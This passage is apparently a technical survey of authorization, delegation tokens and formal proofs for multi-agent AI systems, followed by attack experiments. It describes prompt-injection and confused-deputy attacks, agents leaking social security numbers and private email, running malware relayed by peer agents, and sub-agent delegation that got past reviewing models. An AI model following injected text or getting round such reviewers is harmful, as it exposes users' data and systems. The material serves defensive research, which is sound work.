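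When the reader calls the database, a gateway starts with the reader's token, the leaf of the chain, and works back to the root. At each handover it checks the signature, confirms that the new token met the conditions above, and checks whether anyone has revoked it. It then verifies the policy engine's signature on the root token. The gateway repeats these checks on every call rather than relying on an earlier result. Suresh and Gao measured a median of 151 microseconds for a three-level chain, so this adds very little delay.

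This design also makes revocation simpler. If the company revokes Ana's original token, every token derived from it fails at the next call. A colleague's delegation to the same mailer belongs to a separate chain and keeps working. VERA needed a graph search because it worked out which agents should lose authority, whereas AgentCap can reject one token and accept another from the same agent.

The disadvantage is that an agent can't narrow the action or resource. An orchestrator whose token covers all invoices can't give the reader agent a token for March only, so the policy engine would have to issue a separate one. AgentCap also works only under one administration, and Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work.

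### Transaction tokens and AIMS at the IETF

The IETF has drafts that could bring some of this into OAuth, but they changed several times during 2026. Prakash describes version 04 of *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, as it stood in March. It adds fields for the acting agent and the principal behind it to the transaction tokens that the SPIFFE project wants to use. With such a token, Ana's mail server could establish that her request started the job, even if several services lay in between. But version 04 had no rules for narrowing rights, so each service received the same authority as its caller. It also worked only within one trust domain, which would exclude a mailer run by an outside vendor.

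AIMS, the draft that combines WIMSE, SPIFFE and OAuth, deals more with identity. *AI Identity* describes version 00, as of April, as having two layers. SVIDs and mutual TLS protect each connection, and a WIMSE proof token accompanies each request through proxies and gateways. As with DPoP, the agent signs the method, address and time of the request, so a thief can't use the token without the agent's key.

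*AI Identity* also credits AIMS with credentials that tie an agent to its owner, while Prakash attributes them to the separate WIMSE proposal for agents. It places the words "TODO Security" in the section on security considerations, while Prakash reported them in the section on authorization. Either way, a company could not have built a complete system from that version alone.

### Ana's request in Red Hat's Kagenti build

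Red Hat, a software company, has connected several of these parts in a working demonstration built with Kagenti, an open-source project for running agents. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) sets out its main rule: an agent gets only the permissions that both the user and the agent have. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) explains the connections. If Ana used this system to have the reader open a document, her request would go through these steps:

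1. Ana logs in through Keycloak, which gives her a token in her own name.
2. She chooses the reader from a menu, and her browser sends the request to the agent service, a gateway for all the agents.
3. An Envoy proxy intercepts the request and asks Keycloak to exchange her token for one that names both her and the reader.
4. The agent service forwards the new token to the document service over mutual TLS, using its own SVID.
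5. The document service checks Keycloak's signature on the token, then sends Ana's name and the reader's to Open Policy Agent.
6. Open Policy Agent compares Ana's departments with those the reader may access. It allows the request only if the document belongs to a department on both lists or is public.

In Red Hat's example, Bob belongs to the finance and administration departments and can open three of five documents. When he uses an agent with access to finance and engineering, he can open only the financial report and a public summary. An agent with access to every department still can't show him the personnel guidelines, because he has no right to them. A newly installed agent has no access until someone adds a rule for it, and the system denies access to any agent that isn't acting for a user.

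The demonstration shows that existing software can enforce intersected permissions without changes to the agents' code. The agents never hold tokens, which makes it harder for a hijacked model to leak one. But the demonstration's permissions cover whole departments. If invoices and payroll both belonged to finance, the intersection of Ana's and the reader's permissions would include both.

Red Hat's tokens also reverse the RFC 8693 standard by putting the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`. When one agent delegates to another, the user moves to the innermost `act` claim. Red Hat's policy considers everyone in the chain, but a service that followed the standard would ignore a user in that position. If Bob's request passed through two agents with access to personnel files, such a service might let him read them. Putting Bob in `sub`, and having the authorization server write only the rights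 that Bob and the agents share into `scope`, would avoid this.

The SVIDs identify services, not individual agents, so every agent behind the agent service uses the same certificate, and only the token distinguishes the reader from the mailer. Red Hat argues that a stolen token can't get past mutual TLS, which is true if the thief is outside the system and has no valid certificate. But Red Hat describes no binding between a token and a particular certificate, so another service inside the system could perhaps replay a stolen token with its own certificate. Red Hat doesn't report any attacks on the demonstration, which isn't a supported product.

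Outside services such as Amazon's storage service and GitHub don't accept Red Hat's delegation token. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) adds a credential gateway that checks the token, calculates the intersection and obtains short-lived credentials for the outside service. Credentials for Amazon's storage can carry a session policy, so Amazon enforces the limit itself. The gateway needs enough authority to serve every user and agent, which makes it a potential confused deputy and an attractive target.

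### When is one scope narrower than another?

A program can enforce a rule against widening rights only if it can compare two sets of rights. Within one company, an administrator can make this possible by recording that `invoices.read` is part of `finance.read`. But OAuth lets each service decide what its scopes mean. If Ana's orchestrator holds `mail.internal` and the outside vendor's mail server uses `messages:write`, the names don't show which right is broader. *AI Identity* concludes that without a shared vocabulary, services can't automatically reject a step that widens rights.

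Identical names can be worse because two systems may interpret them differently. At Ana's company, `mail.internal` means mail to its own staff, but the vendor's server might take it to mean mail to the vendor's staff. An authorization server that compared only the names would not detect that the permission had widened, and the mailer could send the summary outside Ana's company with a valid token.

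AIP and InterSAGE check whether one list of rights falls within another, which works if everyone uses the same names for the same rights. Zou and colleagues acknowledge a related danger in InterSAGE, whose open vocabulary for describing agents' abilities could become fragmented or misleading. AgentCap avoids this comparison of rights by requiring the action and resource to stay the same.

Macaroons and Biscuit need less agreement, because a service doesn't have to check whether a new restriction is narrower than an old one. It applies both, so the result can't be broader than either. If the orchestrator adds a check on the invoice's month and the database doesn't supply the month, the check fails and the database refuses the request. But a service can still let the wrong request through if it interprets a restriction differently from whoever added it, so Ana's company would do better to write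 `recipient == colleague@example.org` than `mail.internal`.

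## What formal proofs establish about delegation

AgentCap's gateway can check that each token in a chain is no broader than the one before, but that check alone doesn't show what a group of agents can do together. A formal proof can cover every possible sequence of handovers and requests, including those nobody thought to test. Its value depends on its definition of harm and its assumptions about the system.

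### The actions that a request needs

Ji and colleagues, who judge an agent's actions against its task, give a formal definition of privilege escalation for their access-control system, SEAgent. Let `q` be the user's request and `T_q` the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates its privileges if, at any point while the system works on the request, it takes an action `τ` outside that set:

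```
τ ∉ T_q
```

For Ana's request, `T_q` would contain the calls that read the March invoices, the messages that pass the work between her agents, and one call that mails the summary to her colleague. An action includes its arguments, so mailing the summary to anyone else is a different action and counts as escalation.

An enforcement point can't apply this definition because it can't obtain `T_q`. Ana's request doesn't list the actions, and some of them depend on what the agents find in the invoices. A language model could estimate `T_q`, but hidden text in an invoice could influence the estimate.

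Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, argues that no deterministic procedure can judge the intent behind every ordinary-language task description without error. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs compute, but Patil concedes that this is an analogy and not a formal derivation. The paper's examples are more convincing. An agent might ask another to "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" either to support veterans or to sell their data to insurers. A checker that receives only those words can't distinguish the two cases, whether it uses fixed rules or a language model.

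SEAgent doesn't calculate `T_q` either. It labels agents, tools and databases, and enforces rules about how information may flow between them. In their threat model, Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when hostile input leads them to, though their definition would also cover agents that overstep on their own initiative. Proofs about delegation replace `T_q` with limits that people set in advance, so they don't need to calculate it.

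### Why reach cannot grow down a chain

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a record of delegated authority for one session. Software outside the model signs the record when the session starts and narrows it at each handover. Each agent has a scope with four parts, `(R, A, D, X)`:

- `R` contains the resources that the agent may use, such as the invoice database.
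- `A` contains the types of action that it may take, such as reading.
- `D` contains the classes of data that it may handle, such as confidential data.
- `X` contains pairs of action types that must not both occur in the session.

When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
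```

The receiving agent gets only the permissions that both scopes contain, as in the intersection method, but it gets every prohibition in either scope. Suppose the orchestrator may read files and send external mail, but not both in one session, while the reader agent's role allows only reading. The reader agent's combined scope then allows only reading and still includes the prohibition, which no agent further down the chain can remove.

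APC also limits the damage that an agent could do. Each resource has a cost between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the cost reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% how hard the damage would be to undo, and 20% how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry costs 0.14 and a production database 0.88. An agent `p` can reach a resource `r` if the resource is in its scope and costs no more than the agent has left to spend:

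```
reach(p) = R(p) ∩ { r : cost(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p) }
```

Muruaga's first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, states that an agent's reach never exceeds that of the agent that delegated to it. The proof has five steps:

1. The sub-agent's resources come from an intersection with its parent's resources, so it has none that the parent lacks.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.
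3. The parent's past spending counts against the sub-agent, so the sub-agent's recorded spending is at least as high.
4. It follows from steps 2 and 3 that the sub-agent has no more left to spend than the parent. The parent can therefore afford anything that the sub-agent can.
5. It follows from steps 1 and 4 that the parent can reach everything that the sub-agent can. The same argument applies to every later handover.

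Suppose invoices count 0.3 toward the reader's ceiling and payroll counts 0.7, and both are in the reader's scope. The ceiling is 0.8, and the orchestrator has already used 0.2, so 0.6 remains. The reader can open invoices but not payroll. If it first opens a shared document that counts 0.4, only 0.2 remains, and it can't open invoices either.

Without step 3, the reader's spending would start at zero. It would have the full 0.8 available and could open payroll, although the orchestrator that created it could not. The record must also stay up to date. If the software copied the orchestrator's spending only at the handover, and the orchestrator then spent another 0.5, the orchestrator would have 0.1 left while the reader still had 0.6.

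In the example, the reader lost access to the invoices it needed because it had opened something else first. If a company chose its costs and ceilings badly, its agents would stop halfway through legitimate jobs.

The theorem only prevents an agent's reach from growing, so an orchestrator that passes on its whole scope, ceiling and spending record satisfies it. Muruaga suggests cutting the ceiling to 70% of its previous value at each handover. If the orchestrator had a ceiling of 0.8 and had spent 0.2, its sub-agent would have 0.36 left and the next agent would have 0.192, which is too little for invoices. The cut limits damage in long chains, but the percentage isn't based on what each agent's task requires.

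The theorem also covers only what each agent can do directly. An agent that can read payroll figures but can't send mail may still pass them to an agent that can.

### Forbidden combinations of actions

The prohibited pairs in `X` deal with this kind of cooperation. APC's gateway records every type of action any agent takes during the session. Before it allows another action, it checks whether that action would complete a prohibited pair.

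Muruaga's second theorem, Composition Soundness, assumes that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types. If `X` includes such a pair for each outcome, no sequence of allowed actions can produce any of these outcomes.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose `X` prohibits combining reading with external sending, yet the reader opened payroll and the mailer sent it to an outsider. The gateway must have allowed both actions, one after the other. But when it checked the second, the first was already in its record, so it would have refused, which is a contradiction. Dividing the work between two agents doesn't help an attacker, because the record covers the whole session.

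Some leaks take more than two steps. In one of Muruaga's examples, an agent reads a document, writes the contents somewhere else and then sends them internally, without completing a prohibited pair. APC can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more action types. The proof is similar to the one for pairs, because the gateway blocks the action that would complete the sequence, even if the agent takes harmless actions in between.

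These rules can block legitimate work because they apply to whole types of action. If the reader saved its summary to a file before the mailer sent it to Ana's colleague, a rule against reading, writing and then sending would block her request. The rule against reading and external sending would also stop an agent from emailing a supplier after reading a public price list, unless the company defined a separate action type for public documents.

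The theorem has a short proof because its assumptions are strong. One is that the list of prohibitions is complete. Muruaga measures coverage as the share of listed outcomes that the prohibitions address, so a company could score 100% even if it left a serious outcome off the list. In one of the paper's tests, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. A list of prohibitions also lacks the main advantage of default deny, which is that people report omissions because they block legitimate work.

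The gateway must also make one decision at a time. If it checks a payroll read and an external email at the same time, neither action is in the record yet, and it may allow both. A company with several gateways would need them to share one record and update it one at a time.

The guarantee applies only within a single session, because each new session starts with an empty record. An agent could read payroll figures in one session, keep them in its memory, and send them out in the next. Muruaga tested this kind of attack, and APC allowed it, as expected from the design.

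Finally, the prohibitions must stay fixed during the session, but the user's declared intent can lift some of them before it starts. If Ana asks her agents to send the March invoices to an outside auditor, she authorises both reading and external sending. APC lifts the prohibition on combining the two, because otherwise the agents couldn't do the job. The theorem still holds for the remaining prohibitions, but they may no longer prevent a payroll leak. Other parts of the declaration can restrict the agents to invoices. A declaration can't lift prohibitions on ordered sequences.

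Muruaga argues that a company can strictly enforce prohibited pairs from the first day because they depend on its configuration, not on how well software interprets requests. But if software derives the declared intent from Ana's words, a misreading could lift a prohibition that should have stayed in force.

### Sub-agents that share a budget

The Blast Radius Monotonicity theorem covers each parent-to-child chain separately, so it doesn't limit what two sub-agents use together. Suppose an orchestrator has 0.6 left under its limit and starts two readers. Each can inherit the same record of past use and then use another 0.6. Neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they use 1.2. Keeping one running total for the session would prevent this, but the theorem doesn't require it. The dollar limits in Prakash's AIP tokens have the same weakness.

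*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains how permissions differ from budgets. If an orchestrator copies its permission to read invoices to two sub-agents, neither can do anything the orchestrator couldn't, but if it copies a remaining budget of one dollar to both, together they can spend two dollars.

One solution is to divide the budget in advance. Under the rule in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026), every agent must satisfy this condition:

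```
own cost + sum of its sub-agents' budgets ≤ own budget
```

The proof starts with the agents that don't delegate, each of which stays within its own budget. The total used by these agents and their parent must then fit within the parent's budget. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the orchestrator, so the whole group stays within the original budget. If Ana's orchestrator has 100 tool calls and keeps 10, it could give 60 to the reader and 30 to the mailer. Software can check the whole plan before any model runs.

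A fixed division of the budget can leave one agent short of calls while another has some to spare. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), the system typically keeps 10–15% of the budget in reserve, and agents that finish return their unused share to a shared pool.

*FactGate* (2026) describes another solution, a gateway that limits how much data agents can extract and keeps one account for a task and everything delegated from it. Creating more agents doesn't increase the allowance, and a fact that a parent and its child both request counts only once. However, a new top-level task gets a new account, much as a new APC session gets an empty record. In the prototype, a person must approve each handover, which would be slow for an orchestrator that creates many sub-agents.

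Reclaiming unused budget is risky when messages can be lost. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a coordinator is authorized to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request, but the reply is lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns A's payment to B, which makes a second payment. A's original payment then goes through, so the workers have made three payments with authority for two.

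Their solution is to move units of budget instead of copying them, and to keep a unit charged while the outcome is unknown. Each unit is always in exactly one of six states, which add up to the amount issued:

```
available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued
```

The proof that this total never changes is by induction. Every unit starts as available, and each permitted step moves a unit from one state to another without creating or deleting any. However long the coordinator waited, A's payment would stay in the uncertain state until the payment gateway proved that it had gone through or never could go through. The coordinator could also write the unit off permanently.

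A group of agents can therefore never hold more units than it received. Under the same rule, a reviewer who takes over work from two branches can't add their balances together if both refer to the same units. If a network failure separates the agents, those on each side can spend only the units they already have. Zhu and Wang show that this restriction is unavoidable, because if both sides could spend the same unit, neither could find out in time that the other had done so.

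The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through a gateway that can enforce a maximum charge, and it may leave some of the budget frozen after a failure. A simple shared counter is probably enough for reading invoices, but the extra protection is worthwhile for payments, where a mistaken refund can cost money.

### A person at the start of every chain

Ibrahim and Li prove that their framework allows an agent to use a resource only if the agent has a suitable session and a chain of valid delegations from a person with permission to use that resource.

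The proof follows from how the framework calculates access. The framework treats agents as a separate type from people, so an agent can't gain access through the rules for people. It can gain access only through a new rule, which requires both a delegation chain from someone with the permission and a suitable session. Because the new rule applies only to agents, Ibrahim and Li can also prove that adding it changes no person's access.

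The company must connect the framework to its existing rules correctly. For example, the rule for who can delegate a permission must exclude anyone who lacks it.

Even then, the theorem doesn't require the person with the permission to be the one who asked for the job. Suppose Ana's colleague may read supplier contracts but Ana may not, and both have delegated to the same reader. While the reader works for Ana, the colleague's delegation still satisfies the conditions for opening contracts. Text hidden in an invoice could lead the reader to include contract terms in Ana's summary. Like Hardy's compiler, the reader has two sources of authority and doesn't specify which it is using. Red Hat's demonstration avoids this by checking the rights of the user in the request, and a separate reader identity for each user would also work.

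The session condition applies only to the agent that makes the request. If the company ended the orchestrator's session in the finance department but left its delegations in place, the reader agent could still open invoices through that chain. The theorem also doesn't establish that rights narrow at each handover, and Ibrahim and Li leave formalizing this to future work.

### SentinelAgent's seven properties

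Patil's framework includes narrowing as one of seven properties. A central service signs a token for each handover, and agents can't sign their own. The service is ordinary software, but it uses a small language model to assess intent.

| Property | Requirement | How the service checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | A new token has no rights that the previous one lacked | Compares the two sets of rights |
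| Intent | A sub-task does not contradict the user's request | Uses keyword lists and a language model |
| Policy | Each token keeps all the original policy constraints | Compares the two sets of constraints |
| Traceability | Every action leads back to the user who started the chain | Follows cryptographic links between tokens |
| Containment | A revoked chain stops within a set time | Checks for revocation before or between tool calls |
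| Tool calls | An agent makes only the calls on its list | Compares each call with the list |
| Outputs | An agent returns only permitted types of output | Compares the output's labels with a list |

Patil describes every property except intent as "enforced by construction", meaning that it holds if the service carries out its checks correctly. Patil tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach, and found no violations in 2,744,789 states. This is good evidence for the design, but the model was limited in size, and the result doesn't show that the service's Python code follows the design.

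The containment property is weaker than it sounds. The service checks every call to a high-risk tool, so revocation takes effect immediately. For medium-risk tools, agents check for revocation at intervals. Calls to low-risk tools are only audited later, so nothing limits the number of unauthorised calls before the audit.

The intent property depends on a model's judgement. Patil offers a proof of an upper bound on the chance that a malicious sub-task gets through, but the calculation is wrong. It uses the precision of the keyword filter and the language model (the share of their alarms that are correct) when it should use the share of attacks that each one misses. It also multiplies the two error rates as if they were independent, although a careful paraphrase could fool both. In Patil's stress test, 20 of 23 paraphrased attacks passed the intent check.

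Patil also proves that an attacker who evades up to six of the seven properties still faces some limit. The proof covers all 126 possible combinations, but the result is nearly true by definition, since at least one property always remains. If only traceability remains, the company can find out which chain of approvals led to a leak but can't prevent it.

Patil also tested the system on 516 scenarios. It blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 366 legitimate scenarios. The checks on tool calls and outputs did the same without the intent check. However, Patil designed both the system and the benchmark, and acknowledges choosing attack categories that one of the checks could catch. An attack could still succeed if it had an innocent description, used a permitted call and returned a permitted type of output. For example, an agent could make a biased decision about someone's benefits, and the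 output check would accept it because it had the right label.

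## Attack experiments on multi-agent systems

Other researchers have attacked more ordinary agent systems than Patil's to test whether one agent can get another agent to use its permissions. In most of these experiments, the agent that did the damage had valid permissions and didn't need to fake its identity.

### A search agent that opens the front door

Ji and colleagues demonstrated a confused deputy attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework that runs agents much as an operating system runs apps. The framework broadcasts each message to every agent. In the attack, a user installs a third-party web-search agent that contains hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart lock agent receives the broadcast and opens the door.

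An attacker can also place the instructions in content that a benign search agent retrieves. Ji and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, a system in which agents message each other directly. They don't report the number of attempts or success rates for these case studies, so the results show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

### Waiting for a privileged user

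*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar attack on a system much like Ana's. An orchestrator directs one agent that queries an employee database and another that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission.

An attacker without that permission can't get the numbers by asking for them, however persuasive the request, but can plant instructions in the public table. When someone with permission asks an innocent question that brings up the planted entry, the database agent collects the numbers and prompts the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker, even though the access control works correctly throughout.

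The researchers ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models, varying the wording, the user's question and the size of the database. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. The table gives the average number of user queries per leak, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
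|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

These are all 2025 models. Even Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the numbers in a variant without the email agent, where the planted text was an instruction to copy them into the public table. It leaked them in about one in 78 queries with the smallest database and one in 450 to 500 with the larger ones.

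A strong orchestrator did not make up for a weak sub-agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini behind the other agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instructions, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious wording. With the models swapped, most configurations did not leak. Using a weaker model to save money may therefore be riskier for the agents that read outside text than for the orchestrator.

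An attacker can sometimes exploit an agent's access just by asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private email. The agents complied with most requests, refusing only those that looked overtly suspicious, and disclosed 124 email records. The agents had a right to read that email, but only on their owner's behalf.

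### Do agents trust other agents more than people?

In early experiments described in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked the messages and metadata that agents use to coordinate their work. Their attack succeeded even where earlier attacks on the same models and frameworks had failed. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attack's success rate as 58–90%.

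*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) compared three ways of getting an agent to run malware. Of 18 models, 17 ran it when a user gave the instruction, 15 when the instruction was hidden in a document, and all 18 when another agent had read the document and passed the instruction on. The three models that refused the instruction in the document, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed it when it came from another agent.

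The 100% figure is less striking than it looks, because the researchers called a model vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts, and only one model refused the user but obeyed the agent. The setups also differed. The agent that received the request from its peer was only meant to carry out instructions and return the output, which may explain its obedience just as well as any special trust in other agents does.

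A follow-up test with three of the models supports giving agents narrow permissions. The attack through a peer failed on all three when the receiving agent had only a simple network-testing tool, because the agent extracted the network address it needed and ignored the rest. It succeeded on all three when the agent had a more flexible tool that could start other programs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues made a more careful comparison by giving an executor agent the same planner-written text either as an ordinary user message or with a system prompt stating that a planner had validated and approved the task. They ran 30 harmful scenarios three times each, giving 90 results per model in each condition. The table shows how often the executor complied.

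| Executor | Ordinary user message | "Approved" by a planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1% | 56.7% |

The direction of the effect differed between models, and none of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate test, one sentence telling the executor to evaluate the task independently cut compliance from 60% to 13% for GPT and to 23% for DeepSeek. Agents therefore don't seem to have a fixed tendency to trust their peers.

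Rewording requests had a more consistent effect. For example, a request to make an outsider an administrator became a request to process an access ticket. Across 114 scenarios, rewording raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points for three of the four models and had no measurable effect on Claude. The researchers reworded the requests themselves, but the paraphrase in Naik and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can do it unprompted. The executors had no real tools, and the model that judged their answers classified them as compliant more often than two alternative judges did, so the differences in compliance are more informative than the absolute rates.

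Other work from 2026 is similarly mixed. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests, though the requests were for text rather than actions. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible tasks in a shared environment and found that they typically checked a peer's claims before acting on them.

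### How text gains the standing of a user's instruction

The software around a model, often called a harness, labels each piece of the model's input. System messages contain standing instructions, user messages contain requests, and tool messages contain whatever the tools return, such as the text of an invoice. AI companies train their models to give system and user messages more authority than tool output. This training is one of the main protections against prompt injection, but it depends on the harness applying the right labels.

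He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, found that delegation can change the label. When a main agent hands over a task, the harness gives it to the sub-agent as a user message, although a model wrote it and may have copied it from an attacker's file. The researchers call this instruction privilege escalation and define it with an ordering and a comparison:

```
tool < user < system

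P_k(c) > P(c)
```

`P(c)` is the level at which text `c` first enters the agent, and `P_k(c)` is its level after the harness has carried it into later contexts `k` times. If `P_k(c)` is higher than `P(c)`, the text has gained authority.

In Ana's case, the text could be a hidden line in an invoice. It reaches the reader as tool output, which the reader's model is trained to distrust. If the reader repeats the text in its summary and the orchestrator copies it into the mailer's task, the mailer receives it as though a user had written it. The text is now labelled as user input instead of tool output, but an enforcement point that checks identities and permissions doesn't examine that label, and the mailer's SVID, its token and the company's policy are all unchanged.

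He and colleagues tested six coding agents on 13 objectives, including stealing an API key, deleting a database and opening a computer to remote control. The attacker controlled only files in a code repository that the user had asked the agent to set up. The malicious code was in plain view so that a model could recognise it. The researchers allowed up to ten attempts for each objective and compared their attack with three existing methods that leave the text at the tool level. The results below are for agents that could act without approval.

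| Agent and model | Objectives achieved by the best existing method | Objectives achieved through a sub-agent | Success per attempt through a sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
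| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The existing attack methods did much worse here than the document attack did in 2025. These newer models usually recognised and refused malicious instructions in a file, but they were far less cautious when a sub-agent received the same task as a user message.

Three of the products, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, can have a second model review risky actions. With review turned on, the existing methods achieved none of the 13 objectives, but the attack through a sub-agent still achieved all 13 on all three products. In one test, Codex's main agent read the code of a server with a backdoor and refused to start it. When it delegated the job instead, the sub-agent started the server. The reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the false grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

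The label may not explain the whole effect. A sub-agent also starts a fresh conversation, so it may never see the file that would have made it suspicious, and the researchers adapted their wording to the more cautious models. Giving the sub-agent the same task labelled as tool output, as a control, would have separated these causes. Experiments without sub-agents provide some evidence that the label matters. Harnesses also present stored goals and scheduled tasks as user messages when resuming them. The researchers tried four such routes in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and each achieved all 13 objectives.

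An attacker's text can gain even higher authority, at the system level, if the attacker gets the agent to install a custom sub-agent with malicious standing instructions. This attack is more persistent because it also affects later requests. When the instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective, product and permission mode, and in none of the 26 on Claude Code. When the harmful part was in a separate file, it succeeded in all 117.

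Claude Code's scan of sub-agents' reports doesn't address this attack, because it checks the text a sub-agent returns, whereas the attack uses the task the sub-agent is given. The attacker's text directed how the agents used rights they already had. This isn't privilege escalation in the narrow sense, because the main agent could already run the same commands and no agent gained a new right.

### Trusting an agent's label

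An orchestrator also has to decide which sub-agent to believe. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how the identity each sub-agent displays, such as its model name, affects this decision. In their benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator has four sub-agents, one of which has a harmful goal. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must authorise a sub-agent for each change. The attacker can control one sub-agent's context or its displayed identity. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs with eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3.

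When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful advice in 72.0% of cases on average. Such conflicts were fairly rare, however. The harmful sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 runs, under 3% of the total. More often, no contradicting evidence reached the orchestrator.

When the labels correctly showed which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the harmful response in 25.9% of tasks. Reversing the labels raised this to 74.6%. The share of tasks in which the harmful response governed execution rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. The researchers' examples change the mix of models along with the labels, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

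With the MiniMax-M3 model, proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three harnesses: from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and from 16.7 to 16.9. The last difference is negligible and one model is a small sample, but the results are discouraging for cryptographic identity, which ought to help against spoofed labels. The likely reason is that proof of a sub-agent's identity makes the orchestrator trust it more, even if an attacker has hijacked it, and this applies to SVIDs too. A company should use SVIDs to decide which requests to accept, but should probably keep them out of the text that the orchestrator's model reads.

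### Which attacks would the three defences have stopped?

None of these researchers tested SPIFFE, and most gave their agents few restrictions, so the answers have to come from how each attack worked.

| Attack | Valid SVIDs | Default-deny rule | Token narrowed to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent has the door unlocked | Not alone | Yes, if it limits who may instruct the lock agent | Yes, because a search doesn't need the lock |
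| Planted text leaks private data by email | No | Yes, if it limits recipients | Yes, if the question needs only public data |
| Stranger asks for the owner's mail | No | Only if it considers who is asking | Yes, if the token carries the stranger's rights |
| Repository text reaches a sub-agent as a user message | No | In part, by blocking outside connections and changes outside the project | Rarely, because local commands often need no token |
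| Sub-agent displays a false identity | Yes, if the label comes from the SVID | Only for actions outside its rights | Only for actions outside its rights |

SVIDs alone would have stopped very few of the attacks, because most used the real agents. They would still provide the basis for rules such as one that lets only the user's own assistant instruct the lock agent. Two of He and colleagues' 13 attack objectives were to send out an API key and to send out material from an active session. Binding those credentials to a private key would have made stolen copies useless elsewhere.

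Narrowed tokens would have helped more, provided every handover preserved their limits. Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case close to Ana's, in which a user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox requests a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. If the token had still allowed only reading, the service would have refused the payment.

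A default-deny rule would have stopped many of He and colleagues' attacks only if no model could grant exceptions. Codex can run commands in a sandbox without network access, but the reviewing model can approve actions outside the sandbox, and it did so because of the false user message. A fixed rule in the network would have applied regardless of the message.

Some attacks would have passed all three defences. A coding agent needs permission to run a project's code and change its files, so it could probably still have deleted the application's database. Ji and colleagues give a clearer example from an attack on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asks an agent to let her daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. A guest adds text to the message that substitutes the guest's ID. The agent reads the message and grants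 access as planned, but to the guest instead of the daughter. The agent's identity would be genuine, the policy would allow the call, and a token for admitting one visitor would cover it.

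## Experiments on defences

Dantuluri and Sundi, who proposed the four threats, also built an authorization broker to stop them. The broker, about 160 lines of Python, uses SPIFFE-style identities and checks every tool call outside the model. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token with narrower permissions, which cover only the sub-task. The token works only with the receiving agent's identity.

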